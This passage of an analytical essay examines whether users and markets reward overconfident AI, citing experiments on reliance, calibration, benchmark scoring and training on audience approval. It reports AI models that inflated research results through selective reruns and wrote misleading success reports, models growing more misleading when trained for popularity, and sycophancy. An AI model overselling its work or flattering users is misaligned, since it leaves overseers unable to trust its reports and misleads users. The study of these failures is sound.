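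However, reward models predict what people like imperfectly, and the people who rate answers for developers aren't necessarily typical customers. Ratings can also favor hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used set of ratings given by an AI model, GPT-4V, rather than by people. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Training a chatbot on these ratings might make it hedge too much.

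### Relying on an AI that is wrong

Users can't easily tell which answers to trust. UC Irvine (2025) reported that people tended to overestimate how reliable language models' answers are. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a similar problem among speakers of different languages.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how 3,132 people respond to an AI that is nearly always wrong, in five experiments. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text.

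In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants asked for it.

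| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 2: correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 2: participants' confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Study 3: "I don't know" | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 3: correct | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4: "I don't know" | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
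| Study 4: correct | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three experiments, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it. If they had used the AI only when they had no idea of the answer, they would have got about as many questions right as people without it. So some must have given up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Yet access to AI nearly doubled participants' confidence when they were paid for accuracy, and raised it about two and a half times when they weren't.

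Payment made people more careful. In Study 3, they asked the AI about 4.53 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.27 when no money was at stake, and got more answers right. But they still said "I don't know" far too rarely. Under these rules, answering pays only if you have a more than 50% chance of being right. The averages in Study 2 imply that participants with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 8 cents.

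These experiments show that people rely on AI, but not that they would choose an overconfident AI over a cautious one. Everyone with access to AI had the same system, and the researchers didn't vary how sure it sounded. The confidence figures in the table measure how sure the participants were, not the AI. People might have followed a hesitant AI just as readily, since even a hesitant answer may seem better than none.

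Following AI advice is also sensible when the AI is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. Someone used to those models would have had good reason to trust the answers on screen.

### What happens when an AI admits doubt

A few studies have varied how sure the AI sounds. In an experiment described by Aalborg University, 24 people used a chatbot that answered either confidently or with expressions of uncertainty. As the confidence heuristic predicts, they rated the confident answers as more credible and more often picked the chatbot as their main source when it sounded confident. Some participants reacted differently. One lost trust "immediately" when the chatbot was too assertive, and another thought it sounded honest when it admitted that it wasn't sure.

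Users of a real assistant have disagreed in much the same way. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes interviews with users of an AI tool for policy and development research that sometimes answers "I don't know". One user found even that reply very useful, because it was "half of the answer". Another said they would just use Google if the tool kept doing it. A supplier could lose the second user by being candid, though the interviews record only what people said they would do, not whether they left.

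How people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice may depend on how much they think they know. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. Participants never learned whether the advice was right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes abstained, while the others tended to accept less.

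Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing advice. People with firm views have to reconcile them with the AI's whenever it gives advice, so it's a relief when it occasionally abstains, while beginners just lose help. An AI that abstains might therefore do well among professionals and badly among the general public. But the researchers assigned each person to one version, so the experiment can't show which version people would have chosen.

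### Users who could compare

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 participants which style of advice they preferred. The participants judged whether 40 claims were true and could request advice in eight styles. The "oracle" style gave the key facts directly, which the researchers consider typical of current AI systems. Others encouraged reflection. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, for example, one style asked how ASICS and Nike were connected.

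The oracle produced some of the largest gains in accuracy but came in the middle of the preference ranking. It did no better there than step-by-step explanations or even the probing questions, which didn't improve accuracy. The clear favourite was a style that added related facts and background, some of it distracting. Participants said they liked short advice that was easy to understand.

This counts against the idea that users always favour the most direct assistant. It is weaker evidence about overconfidence, because the oracle's facts were correct and it never claimed more certainty than they justified. Each style also came with its own five claims, so people may have liked some styles partly because of the claims. A more worrying result for accurate suppliers is that participants didn't prefer the styles that helped them most, even though they learned after every claim whether they had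 been right.

Trivia players in another study chose better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which nine teams, made up of 23 experienced players, picked AI teammates from 16 systems. The players knew the systems only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", but could watch them play. On some questions an AI could answer on its own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance at the question. Teams could mute the AI to prevent this.

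Teams tended to pick the better systems earlier. In the in-person tournament, the rank correlation between a system's popularity and the points it scored was 0.76. In the online tournament, it was 0.57, which was not statistically significant with only eight systems. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, though they usually muted them later than they should have.

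One team asked to mute an AI immediately after it made a confident mistake. The AI had heard only the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat when it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ. The calibration hypothesis predicts this reaction, although the team might have muted a less confident AI for such a bad guess too.

On other questions, the players saw two AI answers with confidence scores before settling on their own answer. When they revised their guesses, they cited the scores in only 2.2% of cases, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the two AIs and 35.0% for their own knowledge. They were right to be wary of the scores, because decisions based on them were correct only 52.3% of the time. However, the players were experts who got quick feedback, and the systems used older models whose accuracy ranged from 30%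 to 80%, so it was fairly easy to tell good systems from bad ones.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked people to choose between a confident AI assistant and an equally accurate, better-calibrated one. There also seems to be no public data on whether people use an assistant less, or stop using it, when it expresses more uncertainty. AI companies may be able to find this out from their own records.

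The popularity of AI alone can't show whether users reward overconfidence, because people have other reasons to use it. According to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), people who get news from chatbots and AI summaries seem to prefer them to clicking on individual stories, even though they know the answers are imperfect. They may find AI quicker.

Researchers already have most of what they need to test directly whether users reward overconfidence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of reliance on AI, used two simulated assistants that showed confidence levels from 50% to 95%. One was right as often as its confidence levels implied. The other was right less often, for example about 80% of the time when it showed 95%. Letting people choose between these two would confound confidence with accuracy, because the first would be right 72.5% of the time overall and the second 65%.

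A cleaner test would give both assistants the same answers and raise the stated confidence of only one. Some participants would learn after each question whether the answer was right, and others would not. If participants preferred the overconfident assistant only when they got no feedback, better feedback could solve the problem. If they preferred it in both groups, they would have to want something other than accuracy, or be slow to notice moderate exaggeration, as Price and Stone's students may have been.

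## How far the human precedent carries over to AI

The case that markets will favour overconfident AI rests largely on an analogy with human experts, because no experiment seems to have offered users the relevant choice. The analogy works if users can see how confident a system sounds but not how accurate it is, if suppliers compete for those users, and if suppliers can change how their systems speak. Suppliers can change how an AI system speaks far more easily than a human expert can change how she speaks, but an AI system's accuracy is also much easier to test than a human expert's.

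### Who has made the argument

Several writers have made parts of this argument, though nobody seems to have extended the whole argument from pundits and fund managers to AI. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) cites Price and Stone's work on the confidence heuristic and warns that people will believe a language model's confident mistakes, "assuming that an analogous relationship exists for AI advisors". This warning does not cover which systems people will buy.

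Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* comes closer to a claim about markets. It discusses an OpenAI paper on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The article predicts that if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions, users "would likely abandon such systems rapidly". It concludes that "the business incentives driving consumer AI development remain fundamentally misaligned with reducing hallucinations".

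Its evidence about users is an anecdote from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertainty. A chatbot can also express doubt without refusing to answer, for example by saying that it is 60% sure. Gaertig and Simmons's participants disliked advisers who said they weren't sure, but they were happy with advisers who gave percentages. Users might therefore leave a chatbot that often refuses and stay with one that is well calibrated.

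Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, makes nearly all of this argument about AI, but as speculative fiction. In an imagined 2028, consulting firms market "punchier and confident" AI systems to managers. Evaluations show that a slower, less likeable system is the most accurate, but "few others really care or notice". The accurate system's users include hedge funds, which would lose money by believing a wrong answer.

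Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that developers might end up with persuasive systems even if they would prefer truthful ones, because it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

### Confidence in the format

AI systems can convey confidence through the format of their output as well as its tone. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that AI-written statistical analyses come with neat regression tables, confidence intervals and robustness checks, which non-experts take as signs of rigour. The checks may test the details of an analysis but not whether the data could answer the question at all.

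A shop manager might ask an AI system whether a discount raised sales and get back a table with a narrow confidence interval. If the shop offered the discount only in December, the analysis can't separate the discount's effect from that of Christmas. Before AI, a professional-looking table was some evidence that the analyst knew the methods, because it took training to make one. An AI system can produce a table that looks equally professional whether the data are good or bad.

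The table also doesn't show how likely the conclusion is to be right, so a wrong conclusion is as easy to disown as one stated in a confident tone.

### Building a track record in days

AI models can be tested on the same questions as their rivals, which rarely happens with human experts. Suppose one model is right 81% of the time and another 79%. If their mistakes are independent, a buyer needs about 3,200 questions for the gap to be twice its standard error. Both models could answer that many in a day, whereas the fund manager in the earlier example needed 100 years of returns to show that her lead over the market wasn't luck.

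This is the biggest weakness in the analogy, but it applies only when someone already knows the answers to the questions and the test is sound. In one set of reviews of AI tests, the research group Epoch AI verified one test, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to reach a verdict on another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

A business can instead try a model on its own work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested their successors and four other models. None met the employee standard,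 although the two successors lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. A buyer could not have told from the index alone whether the leading models were good enough for this work.

Such trials take more work than standard tests, and most consumers will never run one. Even buyers who follow the rankings may see little difference between the leading models. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 tied behind them. When models are this close on measured ability, buyers have to choose on something else, which could be price or speed but could also be how sure the answers sound.

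Many buyers also want AI for expert work that is hard to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology) notes that most tests of AI research ability cover only narrow tasks with verifiable results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

More accurate systems could leave users with more undetected mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that users check answers less as measured accuracy rises. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and the share of answers users check falls from 60% to 10%. Undetected mistakes per 1,000 answers would rise from 80 to 90, even though total mistakes would fall from 200 to 100.

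### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compete for high test scores as well as for customers, and most tests give them no reason to make a model admit doubt. Live Science reports that OpenAI's researchers looked at ten major tests and nine gave no points for expressing uncertainty. The United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* lists several of them, including the widely used science test GPQA.

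The OpenAI paper proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than 75% confident, with one point for a right answer, a three-point penalty for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. The table compares two hypothetical models on 100 questions. Both know the answers to 70. One declines the other 30, while the other guesses and gets six right.

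| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Always answers | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

Older versions of the American SAT exam penalized wrong answers. If AI leaderboards did the same, developers would have a strong reason to train models to decline questions they can't answer.

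However, a model that guesses isn't necessarily overconfident. It could guess on all 30 questions, say that it is 20% sure each time, and lose nothing on an ordinary test, which encourages guessing but doesn't score stated confidence. The proposed penalty doesn't depend on stated confidence either, so a model that is right 80% of the time gets the same score whether it claims to be 80% or 99% sure. To reward calibration, a test would have to grade the stated probabilities with a scoring rule, as Moore and Healy did with their quiz-takers.

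### Training a model to win an audience

AI could adapt to what its users like much faster than human experts do. An expert might take years to learn which manner clients like, while a developer can train a model on users' approval and change how it speaks to everyone with a single update.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such training does. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the messages most of the audience preferred. In a second version, these models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

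A separate model compared the messages with the source material and flagged the misleading ones. The table gives the results for the second version. The audience column shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Audience choices won | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
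| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The biggest increase came with the biggest gain in popularity. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. Some of the increases are also too small to mean much. When El and Zou scored the untrained Llama's sales pitches three times, the misleading share ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% could be noise. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misleading sales pitches again increased on average, but election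 disinformation did not.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Misleading claims can't explain most of this preference, because fewer than 3% of the pitches contained one. The training seems to have made the pitches more appealing in general and, as a side effect, added a few extra false claims.

El and Zou measured misleading claims, not stated confidence, but the two can overlap. One trained model stated as fact that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. The experiment supports the claim that training for popularity can make a model less reliable, but it doesn't show that such training raises confidence more than accuracy.

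### Exaggeration or flattery

AI companies that want to look reliable won't always make their systems sound bolder. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) applies the economics of expert reputation to these companies. In its model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, but the AI may be less reliable on the user's own topic. The company decides in advance how the AI will turn its assessments into answers, and it wants each answer to look as if it came from an AI as reliable as advertised. Having the AI report its assessments honestly is never the company's best policy in this model.

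Suppose a homeowner thinks her house is worth £300,000, and the AI's evidence points to £350,000. An AI as good as advertised would give its evidence 90% of the weight and estimate £345,000. The real one should give it only 40%, so its honest estimate is £320,000. An answer further from the homeowner's own figure therefore makes the AI look better informed. If she never checks the answers, the company does best when the AI says £330,000. If she checks every answer, the best figure for the company drops to about £322,000, which is still above the honest estimate.

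The result can reverse if users check surprising answers much more often than unsurprising ones. The company may then gain by moving some answers towards what the user already believes, for example to £310,000, because fewer people will check them. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. A company that wants its AI to look reliable can therefore end up with one that exaggerates or one that flatters, depending on which answers users check. As with the growth forecasts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, the AI distorts an estimate rather than a stated probability.

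Users have some defence against exaggeration. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes a model by Dworczak and Smolin in which a user who doesn't know an AI's reliability does best by limiting the influence of extreme answers.

### When competition helps

Competition could also work in users' favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a user who consults several AI systems with different biases can do as well as she would with one perfect system under certain conditions, roughly that the biases balance out. This might work for political slant, where one system leans left and another leans right. It would do little for overconfidence shared by every system, since a user who got the same mistaken 95% certainty from five systems would have no warning.

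*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) models providers who compete on accuracy and assumes that users choose the provider who is accurate for them. This assumption contradicts the argument that markets reward overconfident experts. The paper also warns that competition may lead providers to exploit users' behavioural weaknesses.

Much depends on who the customers are. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) distinguishes users for whom a wrong answer costs far more than the service from those who treat it as a nuisance, such as people using AI for entertainment. It models how the mix of the two affects how hard sellers work to verify answers. A bank that loses money on a confident mistake has reason to test for overconfidence and pay for a more careful system. But if a developer trains one model for everyone, mainly on the reactions of people chatting for fun, the model may suit those users better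 than it suits the bank.

Mistakes also spread differently when one system serves many people. If 1,000 people ask different human advisers the same question, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 people get bad advice. A second opinion would often reveal the mistake. If they all ask one AI that is equally likely to be wrong and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 get bad advice, and comparing answers won't reveal the mistake. But one person who finds it can warn everyone, and the developer can correct it for all of them at once.

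### Inflated results in AI research

A recent test shows how hard it can be to check expert work by AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol try to invent a better way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. The test compared their results with a recent method, developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen that method.

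On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. For the same running time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, yet both models wrote reports that implied success.

Part of the trick was to repeat nearly identical training runs and benefit from the lucky ones. If luck typically moves a run's score by one point, a researcher who runs a useless method ten times and reports only the best result will beat the average by about 1.5 points. In its working notes, Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described their methods in impressive detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

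Owen and Bye could see through this because they had the models' working notes and a known human result for comparison. People who pay for original research usually have no such result, because they are paying to learn something nobody knows. Even with these advantages, Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, which removes much of the benefit of using AI.

The case is weaker evidence about markets, because it involved two models and one task, and no customers chose between the reports. It also doesn't look like sincere overconfidence, because the models acknowledged in their notes that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence, but whatever the cause, such a report would mislead its reader.

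Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports a similar pattern across ordinary work, with AI systems overselling what they have done and leaving out problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks and on those a program can't easily check. We would expect this if training rewarded work that merely looked good wherever checking was weak. But AI systems also fail more often on hard tasks, so they have more problems to leave out. Michael and colleagues also point out that overconfidence on hard questions may come from a loose link between confidence and accuracy, without any motive.

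### From confident mistakes to catastrophe

A confidently wrong AI is different from one with harmful aims, just as an engineer who wrongly believes a bridge is safe is different from a saboteur. The engineer's past predictions would reveal the problem if enough of them could be checked against outcomes, but the saboteur might be perfectly calibrated and lie only about this bridge. Better calibration would therefore do little to show whether an AI is safe or just good at hiding dangerous actions. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who doped for years without getting caught.

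In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua argues that overconfidence could be an "existential problem" even if an AI has no harmful aims. Early AI systems powerful enough to transform society might build dangerous technology or design new institutions that they wrongly believed were safe. One reader replied that any AI capable enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence and correct it. Another answered that it might notice the problem but be unable to fix it without getting worse at other things, since the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated. A further objection was that overconfident systems would give people an early warning by attempting plans that failed, though this is reassuring only if the first failures are small.

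Several more things would have to go wrong before market pressure for confident AI led to a catastrophe:

1. The pressure would have to affect the systems that advise on the most dangerous decisions, as well as consumer chatbots. The people who make those decisions have the strongest reasons to test what they use.

2. Someone would have to act on a mistaken judgment, or let the AI act on it, in a situation where the damage was enormous and irreversible.

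3. Reviewers would have to miss the mistake. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can find and fix faults while they can still check what a system did, but can't reliably do so once it is smarter than they are. It says that current models have not reached that point.

4. Other safeguards, such as a gradual release or the ability to shut the system down, would have to fail too.

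Forethought's 2024 essay gives a reason to take the second step seriously. It argues that most of the risk of AI taking over comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want a takeover but underestimate the danger. The author would more than halve their estimate of the risk if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. That is one person's judgment, and overconfident AI advice is only one of many things that could distort those beliefs.

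*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes that any decision to release a powerful AI system should come with a well-calibrated prediction that it is safe. Track records are least useful for this kind of prediction. Suppose an AI adviser says each new system has a 99% chance of being safe, when the true figure is 95%. Over 20 releases, the chance of at least one disaster is 64%, not the 18% implied by the adviser's figure. But if the first 19 releases go well, an observer who started out undecided between the two figures should favour the adviser's by about 2 to 1.
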